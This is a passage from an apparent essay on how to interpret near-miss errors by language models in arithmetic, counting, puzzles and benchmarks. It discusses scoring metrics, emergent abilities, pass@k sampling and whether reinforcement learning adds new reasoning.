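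### Does collapse on long problems count against a procedure?

Dziri and colleagues also argued mathematically that errors must accumulate. If each step has a probability ε of going wrong, all *n* steps go right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate, a hundred steps all succeed only 37% of the time. The same calculation applies to someone who knows the procedure and sometimes slips, so a decline in accuracy as the number of steps grows favours the approximation view only if it is steeper than slips would produce.

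GPT-4's decline does look too steep for slips alone to explain. Its score of 59% on problems that require nine single-digit multiplications implies about 94% accuracy on each multiplication. At that rate, GPT-4 should have solved about 23% of five-digit by five-digit problems, which require 25 such multiplications, yet it solved almost none. The comparison is rough, because longer columns and larger carries could make slips more frequent.

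A more recent result may only look like a collapse. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) tested models on arithmetic in base 7, where 5 × 4 is written as 26 (two sevens and six). This changes a familiar detail but not the method. Base-7 multiplication was the hardest task, while the models solved every base-10 addition problem. DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, failed to solve 6% of base-7 multiplication problems in 32 attempts when the numbers had three digits, and 74% when they had four.

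If all problems of one length are equally hard, 6% unsolved implies that a single attempt succeeds about 8% of the time. If accuracy per digit product stays the same, moving from nine products to sixteen cuts that success rate to about 1.2%, which would leave 67% of problems unsolved. Fifty problems at each length are too few to distinguish 67% from 74%, so a constant rate of slips could account for almost the whole jump. The dispute over Apple's 2025 paper on puzzles, *The Illusion of Thinking*, involves the same kind of question.

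Dziri and colleagues' mathematics may also explain why reasoning models avoided the collapse. Suppose a wrong calculation gets back on track at each step with probability *c*. Accuracy on very long problems that repeat one step then cannot stay above *c*/(*c* + ε). With an error rate ε of 1% per step and *c* at 0.1%, the ceiling is 9%. They assumed that recovery happens only by luck, but a model that checks its work can do better. If *c* rises to 20%, the ceiling is 95%.

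*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager et al., 2025) tested models on multiplying numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Models that did little or no reasoning performed very poorly, and none scored above 60% on a measure of how many leading digits are right before the first error. Results improved only when models used between 5,000 and 30,000 reasoning tokens on a single calculation. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but could not rule out hidden tools. In an informal check, *LLM Mental Math* (2025), no model could solve a nine-digit multiplication in May 2025. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 of their multiplications right.

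No stored table could cover numbers of that length, and an estimate would almost never be exact. So those three models can multiply, unless they were using an undisclosed calculator. The approximation view remains plausible for answers that models give with little or no reasoning.

### Counting letters and sliding tiles

Extra reasoning has helped much less with counting. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (2026), Dai and Fan asked 126 model variants how many times a symbol appeared in a list such as "a, a, a". They started with 16 random lengths around 32 items and moved on to longer lists if the average error was below 5%. Every model's counting limit was far below the amount of text it could accept. Reasoning versions often used several times as many tokens as ordinary ones, with little or no gain.

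Beyond their counting limits, models jumped to round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far away, rather than drifting gradually from the right count. Gemma 3 27B made its first error at 27 items and was soon answering 60, then 100. Dai and Fan point out that a model's errors should grow smoothly if it is estimating quantities. They conclude that models step through a limited number of internal states, much as a person counts on their fingers, and guess when these run out.

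If this is right, counting fits neither the slip reading nor the approximation reading very well. The models have something like an exact method with a short range, and most of their failures are not near misses. Changing the repeated letter or the separator moved the limit for several models, which would not happen if they had a general method of counting. But the 5% pass mark lets a model miss by several items on a list of a hundred, so passing does not prove that the model counted exactly. People also lose count of hundreds of identical letters unless they mark them off. A prompt that made the models number each item would be a fairer test of whether they can count under suitable conditions.

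The clearest case of high scores without a general procedure comes from a small language model built for the purpose. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained it on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. He generated a million random boards, had an algorithm solve each one, and wrote the boards and moves as strings of symbols. The model learned to predict the next symbol, and so the next move.

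On 3,000 new boards, the model played exactly the algorithm's moves on 2,996. It solved two of the others by a different route and failed on the remaining two. It could not have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. Yet when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, it made a few wrong moves and then tried an illegal one. It also failed on a board that was already solved, and it assigned probabilities above 97% to its first mistakes.

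Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the model had hardly ever started from a nearly solved board. But every solution it completes passes through a board one move from the end, and there it makes the right move. It had learned to finish a long solution that it had begun, but not to solve whatever board it was given. The failure shows that a model can follow a procedure almost perfectly on typical problems and still lack a rule that a child would consider the easiest part. Large models may not have the same gaps, since this one is tiny and was trained only on puzzle solutions.

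### When heuristics are good enough

One reply to the approximation view is that people do not follow textbook procedures either. Someone working out 347 × 286 in their head might round 286 up to 300, get 104,100, and then subtract 347 × 14, which is 4,858, to get 99,242. This method is exact even though it is not long multiplication, and anyone who can use it reliably can multiply. A person who stops at 104,100 has only estimated. So a model's use of heuristics is evidence against its ability only if the heuristics leave out the correction.

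A bolder reply is that a large enough collection of heuristics is the capability. This has some merit for multiplication, but the heuristics would have to become very complex. Rules for the leading digits and the last digit are simple. To get the hundreds digit right for every pair of three-digit numbers, such as 347 × 286, the heuristics must account for six digit products and the carries between them. Once they produce every digit correctly for numbers of any length, they do the same job as the multiplication procedure, whatever form they take, and would count as competence under Millière and Rathkopf's standard of a general and flexible method.

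Other abilities have no exact procedure to compare with. Judging whether a joke will work, for example, may consist entirely of applying good heuristics, in people as much as in models. A critic who calls a model's performance on such a task "only an approximation" would have to say what the real ability includes that the model lacks.

When a task has an exact procedure, researchers can test cases where a good approximation would give a different answer. In multiplication, they can score the middle digits separately, because the outer digits can be found with shortcuts. They can also check whether accuracy on longer numbers falls by as much as a constant error rate per step would predict. Changing the number base tests whether the model's method still works when a familiar detail changes. A model that answers 20 to 5 × 4 in base 7 has ignored the change, since the correct answer is 26.

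Another test is to alter the model's written working. Suppose a researcher changes one partial product of 347 × 286 from 27,760 to 27,860 and asks the model to finish. A model that adds the written numbers will answer 99,342. If it answers 99,242 without mentioning the altered figure, it probably didn't get the answer by adding them.

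## The view that closeness depends on the measure

The slip and approximation readings both treat 99,142 as close to 99,242, the correct answer to 347 × 286. On the third view, how close it is depends on the measure of distance. Another wrong answer, 99,250, is numerically closer because it misses by 8 rather than 100, but it has two wrong digits, while 99,142 has one. A near miss may therefore reveal more about the choice of measure than about the model.

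### Ways of measuring a miss

Researchers measure closeness by the size of the error, the number of wrong digits, or the edit distance. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of characters or tokens needed to turn one string into another. A teacher might instead count the steps of the working that need correcting.

These measures rank four wrong answers to 347 × 286 differently. The token counts are based on how GPT-5 splits numbers, and the last column assumes the solver used long multiplication.

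| Wrong answer | Misses by | Wrong digits | Token edits | Steps to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99,142 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 (restore a carry) |
| 99,250 | 8 | 2 | 1 | Unclear |
| 9,924 | 89,318 | 4 | 1 | 1 (copy the final 2) |
| 36,782 | 62,460 | 4 | 2 | 1 (shift a partial product) |

The last answer comes from writing the third partial product as 6,940 instead of 69,400. Someone who makes this mistake does nearly all of the multiplication correctly, but gets a result little more than a third of the correct answer.

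When language models add long numbers, they sometimes carry a digit wrongly or misalign the two numbers, so that they add the wrong pairs of digits. Bie and colleagues measured the edit distance of wrong answers to sums with 40 to 80 digits, and for most models the errors fell into two clusters. Carry errors usually left the answer a few edits from the correct one, while alignment errors usually left it far away. Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made mostly alignment errors. By edit distance, Claude would seem to have more near misses, even if each model typically made a single mistake. Some misaligned answers probably contained several mistakes, though, since models tend to make further errors as they go.

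Whether closeness is measured by size or by digits also matters for short sums. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) report that language models asked for 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833, are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When they gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers to Llama 3 8B, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. Most of these errors are near misses if one counts wrong digits, but an answer off by 200 is a poor estimate.

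Language models' ratings of how similar two numbers are reflect both numerical distance and edit distance. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. Numerical distance, measured on a scale that reflects ratios, explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings. Edit distance alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Telling the models to treat the numbers as integers reduced the influence of edit distance but did not remove it.

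In a follow-up test, models had to choose which of two chemical concentrations was more similar to a target. For a target of 331, the options might be 231, which differs in one digit, and 357, which is much closer in size. Models sometimes chose wrongly because of matching digits. An AI judge asked whether an answer is "close", without a definition of the term, may therefore apply a mixture of measures that nobody chose.

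### How scoring can turn steady progress into a jump

The best-known argument about measures concerns emergent abilities, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines as abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores stayed close to zero for GPT-3 models below about 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), then rose sharply.

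Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring could have produced such jumps. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, that the answer has *L* tokens, and that errors are independent. An exact match requires every token to be right, so:

P(exact match) ≈ *p*ᴸ

Expected number of wrong tokens ≈ *L*(1 − *p*)

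For an answer of five tokens, steady improvement in *p* gives:

| Accuracy per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The average number of wrong tokens falls by 0.5 from each row to the next, but the first step adds about 5 percentage points to the exact-match score and the last adds 26. Longer answers make the curve steeper. With 20 tokens, exact match is about one in a million at *p* = 0.5 and 12% at *p* = 0.9. On a test with a few hundred questions, the weaker model would score zero.

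Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When answers had four or five digits, exact-match scores seemed to jump at the largest sizes, but the same outputs showed smooth improvement when scored by token edit distance. Using more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models were right more often than chance.

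Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed there. One was exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model assigned its highest probability to the correct option. For Google's LaMDA models, jumps under the second rule disappeared when the team used the Brier score, which takes account of how much probability the model gives each option. The team also created a jump on purpose, using small networks that classified handwritten characters. These networks improved steadily when scored one image at a time, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when they had to get a whole sequence right.

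In the preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues say that researchers' metrics create emergent abilities. In the conference version, they say that the choice of metric can explain these abilities, which is closer to what the experiments show. They also state in the preprint that language models might still have emergent abilities.

This argument shows that a score of zero can hide real progress, which gives some support to the view that nearly right answers contain information. But it also shows that near misses are common at middling accuracy, even without hidden mastery. In the same simple model, the ratio of answers with exactly one wrong token to fully correct answers is *L*(1 − *p*)/*p*. For five tokens, this is 5 to 1 when *p* is 0.5, and answers with one error outnumber correct ones until *p* reaches five sixths.

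The formula also assumes that every token is equally hard, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. For example, the hypothetical estimator guesses only the two middle digits, and its average accuracy per digit is 64%. If each digit is a token, the formula correctly predicts 1.8 wrong digits per answer, but it also predicts that 11% of answers will be exactly right. The true figure is 1%, because all the errors fall on the two guessed digits.

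Real errors can be uneven too. Bie and colleagues found that carry errors in long additions were concentrated in columns where the digits add up to 9 or 10, about a fifth of all columns. A constant error rate at each of these columns described several models' errors fairly well, and Gemma 3 27B's especially well. A typical 75-digit sum has about 15 such columns, so the number of digits is a poor guide to its difficulty.

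### Objections to the scoring explanation

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation a year earlier and found it incomplete. The jumps remained when they rescored three text-generation tasks with measures that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which count words and phrases shared with a reference answer. But a measure that gives partial credit can still change abruptly. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, a small rise in the error rate per token made one version of ROUGE fall sharply.

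Wei and colleagues also measured loss, which falls as a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. On all six tasks they examined, loss fell among small models while their ordinary scores stayed near chance. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' view that such scores can hide progress, but Wei and colleagues could not use loss to predict when the scores would rise.

Jason Wei replied to the criticism in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He wrote that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. While 37 may be closer than −2.591, he argued that any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. He accepted that a smoother measure would be valuable if it predicted exact-match scores, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one did. He also pointed out that even the loss had a large kink on one task, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

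In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. Barak accepts that a different measure can make an abrupt improvement disappear, but argues that many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require every step to succeed. One error can derail a long chain of thought. And before anyone has solved a task, people may not know how to divide it into parts on which they could measure progress.

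The hurdle comparison also suggests that a near miss is useful evidence when more of the same ability would lead to success. A jump of 95 centimetres makes success at a metre seem likely because the jumper only needs to jump a little higher. But getting the outer digits right more reliably would not help the estimator find the middle ones.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found a similar problem with edit distance. In their preliminary analysis of a word-unscrambling task, edit distance improved and then levelled off as models grew. Both edit distance and an alternative measure they devised were poorly related to exact match. A model could, for example, copy the scrambled word "plaent" and be only two edits away from the answer, "planet", without having unscrambled anything.

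In their main experiments, Wu and Lo scored 56 models on a continuous measure based on the probability of the correct option. Performance still rose sharply on an arithmetic test and on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They explain this by a difference between easy and hard questions. As models grow, performance on hard questions first worsens and then improves, while performance on easy questions improves, worsens and improves again. The early changes roughly cancel out, so the average stays flat until both groups improve together.

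One of their hard questions asks where heat does not flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question didn't contain "not", and only 18% to the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy". Attending to most of the question but missing one word may therefore lead a model further from the answer, even by a measure that gives partial credit.

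Later research supports neither side entirely. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a finding by Du and colleagues that some abilities appear once pre-training loss falls below a certain level, even under continuous measures. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of metric explains some reported jumps, but researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in losses on individual examples and inside models during training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump survives changes in the metric, the prompts and the mix of easy and hard questions.

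Wei's demand for prediction is the more useful test for near misses. *TimeStampEval* (2025), which tests how well models locate a passage in a transcript, is an encouraging case. Small models often missed completely, medium-sized ones were often off by one, and the largest turned many of those near misses into exact matches. Off-by-one answers were a stage on the way to success, at least across model sizes. But when the query came before the transcript, off-by-one answers stayed rare and never became a distinct stage. A larger model's success also does not show that the smaller one already had the ability.

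### How much one near miss proves

To measure how strongly an answer supports one explanation over another, divide the probability of that answer under the first explanation by its probability under the second. This is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying it by the starting odds gives the new odds. For the two invented models, the slipping multiplier and the estimator, the ratios are:

| Answer to 347 × 286 | Slipping multiplier | Estimator | Likelihood ratio |
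|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 1% | 70 to 1 for the multiplier |
| One digit off | 20% | 18% | 1.1 to 1 for the multiplier |
| Further off | 10% | 81% | 8.1 to 1 for the estimator |

A near miss hardly raises the odds in favour of the multiplier. If attempts are independent, it would take 41 one-digit misses in a row to raise them as much as a single right answer does.

A different measure can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a near miss is any wrong answer within 1% of the correct product. Every answer the estimator can give lies between 99,002 and 99,992, which is within that range, so all its wrong answers, 99% of the total, are near misses. The slipping multiplier is wrong only 30% of the time, so at most 30% of its answers are near misses. A near miss is now at least 3.3 times as likely to come from the estimator as from the multiplier, if both give the same number of answers. The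 answer 99,142 is a near miss under both definitions, but it would be weak evidence for multiplication under the earlier definition and stronger evidence against it under this one.

The contradiction arises because both definitions discard information. The observer knows that the answer was 99,142 and should compare how often each model would give exactly that number. The estimator gives it 1% of the time. If half of the multiplier's one-digit slips are this dropped carry, the answer favours the multiplier by 10 to 1. If its slips are spread evenly over all possible one-digit errors, the answer favours the estimator by 2.2 to 1.

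This calculation does not use distance. Distance is a convenient summary when researchers cannot say how often a method would produce each answer, but it can mislead. The answer 99,250 is only 8 away from the correct product, but it ends in 0, and any method that handles the units digit correctly gives an answer ending in 2. A method that estimates the product to the nearest 50 would give 99,250 every time, so the numerically closer answer is the better sign of a rough method in this case.

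A claim that a model's errors are close therefore needs a baseline from a plausible rival method, because almost any model will look good next to one that picks digits at random.

### Comparing reported near misses with a baseline

The near misses reported in *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) are less striking when compared with random guessing. Models were asked to find the first wrong step in a solution to a maths problem. In one dataset, 45% to 60% of the wrong guesses were within one step of the right place, which the paper cites as evidence that the models' predictions "remain close". But the median solution had only five steps. If the first error is equally likely to be at any of five steps, a wrong guess chosen at random will be within one step of it 40% of the time.

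In a second dataset, where the median solution had 12 steps, about 25% of wrong guesses were within one step and nearly 50% within two. The same calculation gives chance rates of 17% and 32%. These baselines are rough because they treat every solution as having the median length, but they suggest the models did somewhat better than random guessing, though by much less than the raw figures imply. The 40% near-miss share in *Humanity's First Exam* is also hard to interpret without a similar comparison.

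Levy and Geva's result holds up better. They found that about 80% of Llama 3 8B's addition errors were in a single digit. If the correct sum is 833, a random wrong answer between 0 and 999 would differ from it in only one digit about 3% of the time, but that baseline is too easy. A stricter baseline is a random guess among the 20 wrong answers within 10 of the sum. Eleven of those differ from 833 in one digit, so this baseline would reach 55%. Most of its one-digit errors would be in the last digit, though, whereas most of Llama's errors on sums of seven numbers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100, which leave the last digit correct. The pattern of errors therefore rules out this kind of estimate more clearly than the 80% figure does.

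Answers in words need a different measure. *Eye-Q* contains 1,343 picture puzzles in English, Persian and Arabic, including some that require moving between English and Persian. It compares each wrong answer with the correct phrase by using a model to turn both into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and calculating their cosine similarity, which measures how closely the embeddings point in the same direction. Higher values mean that the phrases are closer in meaning. The comparison includes only puzzles that a model had still failed after up to three attempts.

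Most wrong answers had low similarity to the correct ones in all four groups of puzzles. *Eye-Q* concludes that the models usually failed to identify the right clues in the picture, rather than finding the idea and wording it differently. The analysis does not report how similar two unrelated phrases would be, so it is hard to tell whether the wrong answers were any closer than chance.

Two other results from *Eye-Q* support its conclusion. Giving models up to two chances to revise a wrong answer raised average accuracy from 11.5% to 15.6%, and revealing a quarter of the letters raised it to 18.1%. If most wrong answers had been almost right, models would probably have corrected more of them with this help.

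Similarity of meaning is still an awkward measure for these puzzles, because many depend on puns or on words that sound alike. A solver could interpret most of a picture correctly and arrive at a phrase with an unrelated meaning. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch puzzles in which one word has to fit three clues, uses a measure closer to the task. It sorts wrong answers by whether they fit two clues, one or none, with a separate category for other forms of an accepted word. It also reports a check of 532 wrong answers that models had given repeatedly. Only three should have counted as correct, so strict scoring had hidden few right answers there too.

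Counting the clues an answer fits gives credit for a partial solution, but this measure also needs a baseline. A word that fits two of the three clues might come from a solver who considered all three and narrowly failed, or from one who ignored the third.

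## Does another attempt produce the right answer?

The cheapest way to test whether a near miss was a slip is to ask the question again, sampling a fresh answer each time. Suppose that a single attempt is right with probability *p*, and so wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Separate attempts do not affect one another, so all *k* of them are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one is right is therefore:

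pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The chance that every attempt is right is:

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

With more attempts, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. The slipping multiplier, which is right 70% of the time, and the estimator, which is right 1% of the time, come out like this:

| Attempts | Multiplier: at least one right | Multiplier: all right | Estimator: at least one right | Estimator: all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
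| 1 | 70% | 70% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 91% | 49% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 3% | 10% | Almost 0 |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Almost 0 | 63% | Almost 0 |

The multiplier usually gets the right answer by its second attempt. The estimator would have a more than 99% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 459 attempts, even though it never multiplies. When a question has few plausible answers, a high pass@k at large *k* is poor evidence of ability.

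The formulas apply to one question at a time, and a benchmark average can hide whether another attempt could fix a model's errors. A model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly scores 50% with one attempt and 94% with four. A model that always gets half the questions right and never gets the others scores 50% with either one attempt or four, because another attempt can't fix any of its errors.

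### The most frequent answer

Counting how often each answer appears separates the two invented models better than waiting for one success. In a hundred attempts, the multiplier gives 99,242 about 70 times, and no other answer comes close. The estimator gives each of its 100 candidates once on average. Some candidate will lead by chance, usually with four or five appearances, but it is no more likely than the others to be 99,242. The estimator's most frequent answer is therefore right only 1% of the time, however many attempts it makes.

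Developers use the same idea to improve accuracy by sampling several chains of thought and keeping the most common final answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this method, called self-consistency, to Wang and colleagues (2023).

The method fails when a model makes the same error every time. A model that always lost the carry would favour 99,142, and one that estimated to the nearest 50 would favour 99,250. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) reports that a small reasoning model gave the same near miss, 89/125 (0.712), in 125 of 128 attempts at a competition problem whose answer is 179/250 (0.716). The model could identify the subtle step that leads to the right answer, but then doubted it and went back to the simpler result.

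### Restarting wrong solutions partway

Subhnil and colleagues restarted wrong solutions partway through to look for the point where each went wrong, which starting again from the beginning does not reveal. They gave two Qwen3 reasoning models (4 billion and 8 billion parameters) about 36,000 hard maths problems and sampled at least four attempts at each. The smaller model produced 28,699 wrong attempts and the larger one 24,871.

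The researchers cut each wrong attempt into steps of at least 400 tokens. They ran eight continuations, or 16 at some points, from the start, each of the first two steps and every second step after that. They set the success rate for calling a point recoverable at 0.1 so that one lucky success in 16 would not be enough.

They also trained a "confidence probe" to predict from the model's hidden states whether its final answer was right. The probe missed an error if it put the chance of a right answer at 50% or more.

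| Type of failure | Share, smaller model | Missed by probe | Share, larger model | Missed by probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap (unrecoverable from the start) | 56% | 71.7% | 53% | 79.7% |
| Became unrecoverable partway | 39% | 71.4% | 38% | 81.5% |
| Near miss (recoverable throughout) | 5% | 49.0% | 9% | 46.6% |

Near misses are rare by this test, but most of them look like slips. Among the attempts used to test the probe, 59% of near misses had a point from which more than three quarters of continuations succeeded. The same was true of 18% of the smaller model's attempts that became unrecoverable partway, and 20% of the larger model's. These percentages are somewhat inflated because they use the highest of many noisy estimates for each attempt.

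"Capability gap" is a strong term for what the researchers measured. They stopped each continuation after 4,096 tokens, although the original attempts could run to about 16,000, so a model might have solved some of these problems with more tokens. Eight continuations is also a small sample. If the true success rate is 10%, eight independent tries will all fail 43% of the time. The researchers also made a second set of labels for the smaller model, using half as many continuations. Of the 815 attempts labeled in that set as becoming unrecoverable partway, 76 were labeled capability gaps in the main set and 8 were labeled near misses. The method can also overstate capability, because a continuation that reached the right answer through bad reasoning counted as a success.

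Whether a probe detects near misses more often than other failures depends on how researchers train it. The first probe did, which might suggest that a model's hidden states contain information about the error. A second probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, tended to score near misses as more likely to be right than attempts that had become unrecoverable.

### Sixteen attempts at easy tasks

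Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, designed Humanity's First Exam to measure how consistently models perform simple tasks. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The exam has 136 families of four prompts. Each family has an original and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. At least three of four people solved each original. Every prompt had also made at least one model fail while the team was writing the exam.

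Each of 18 models attempted every prompt six times. The team used these results to estimate what they call family pass@4, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a family (four per prompt) would be right, and family pass^4, the chance that all 16 would be right. The second measure penalizes errors severely. If one of a prompt's six attempts is wrong, only five of the 15 ways to choose four attempts exclude it, so the prompt's pass^4 falls from 1 to 1/3.

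| Model | One attempt | At least one of four, same prompt | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 100% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 98.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude from the high family pass@4 scores that leading models rarely fail these tasks because they lack the underlying capability. But a model can get full marks for a family by solving one of its four prompts in three out of six attempts, even if it never solves the other three.

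Repeated attempts at the same prompt are better evidence. Allowing four attempts raises Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's score from 68.7% to 83.6%, recovering nearly half of its failures. It recovers almost none of GPT-6.2 Astra's, because Astra fails very few prompts but nearly always fails the same ones. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes got right.

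A model that fails a prompt six times mostly passes the variants, which it should also fail if it lacked the skill. Gemini 4 Carbon has a 93.8% chance of getting four out of four on a single prompt. If its failures on the four prompts of a family were unrelated, its family score would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. Its actual score is only slightly higher, at 80.5%. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one prompt.

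Models from different companies tend to fail the same prompt, so random slips do not explain the pattern either. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three prompts combined in 11 of 324.

The most likely explanation is that these prompts contain some particular obstacle. An AI judge attributed 73% of wrong answers to errors in reading images, and partly hidden or overlapping objects were a recurring cause. If a model counts the mugs correctly in three pictures and miscounts the fourth six times out of six, its ability to count depends on what the picture looks like. This is a gap in the ability if spotting a half-hidden mug is part of counting mugs, and an auxiliary factor otherwise. The exam may also contain more of these obstacles than ordinary use would, because the writers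 kept only prompts that a model had answered incorrectly. Six failures do not prove that a model can never succeed, since a model with a 10% chance per attempt would fail all six 53% of the time.

This makes the exam's near misses harder to interpret. A model that always overlooks the same hidden mug will be off by one every time, so a close answer does not mean another attempt will fix it. Near misses made up 40% of failed prompt-model pairs by the main judge's count and 32% by the second's, and a larger share of the counting errors (173 of 303).

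Some of the failures are clearly slips. The judge found 132 cases, nearly all from small models, in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

Extra reasoning also helps much more with text than with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Many of its symbolic errors at low effort were therefore failures of performance.

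People would also find it hard to get 16 answers right in a row. The human testers answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly. If their errors were independent, someone with that accuracy would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. The team did not test people this way, but a model can have the skill and still have a low family pass^4.

### Does reinforcement learning only make existing solutions more likely?

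Repeated sampling is also the main evidence in a dispute about reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. If this training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it already produced occasionally, the model had a latent capability to solve many of the problems it got wrong before training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

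A made-up example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But given 200 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model find its existing solutions sooner, but adds no new ones and loses some. For two competition problems, they also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found that these solutions resembled what the base model was already likely to write.

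Base models could have guessed some of these answers, so the team read the reasoning on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had answered 25 such problems correctly, and it had at least one valid solution for 24 of them. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, it had at least one valid solution for five of six such problems, excluding an ambiguous case.

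Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that guessing is a bigger problem than this suggests. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone picking from these at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts, about the same as the estimator's chance in a hundred attempts.

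They therefore proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. They applied it to a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter measure for the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 attempts.

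The advantage was much smaller on two easier sets of problems, which the base model could already solve given enough attempts. There was no advantage on Minerva, which includes many physics questions unlike those in the training. In programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass the tests, another trained model beat the model it was trained from on most versions of one benchmark, even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues had found that base models could overtake trained ones in programming too when given many attempts, but they tested different models.

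Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer could improve the reasoning. If valid reasoning leads to the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does, it will be rewarded more often, and training will make it more common. But some invalid reasoning remained when they repeated the training. The model came to answer many problems correctly almost every time, yet for a typical one of these, only about 70% of the correct answers had fully valid reasoning.

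The two groups' evidence has opposite weaknesses. Wen and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning and checked only some of its verdicts by hand. Yue and colleagues did all their checking by hand, but on only a few dozen problems.

Yang asked whether the crossovers were real. Among nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues relied on, only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and that result did not hold after correcting for multiple tests. But the tests were often too weak to detect a small crossover.

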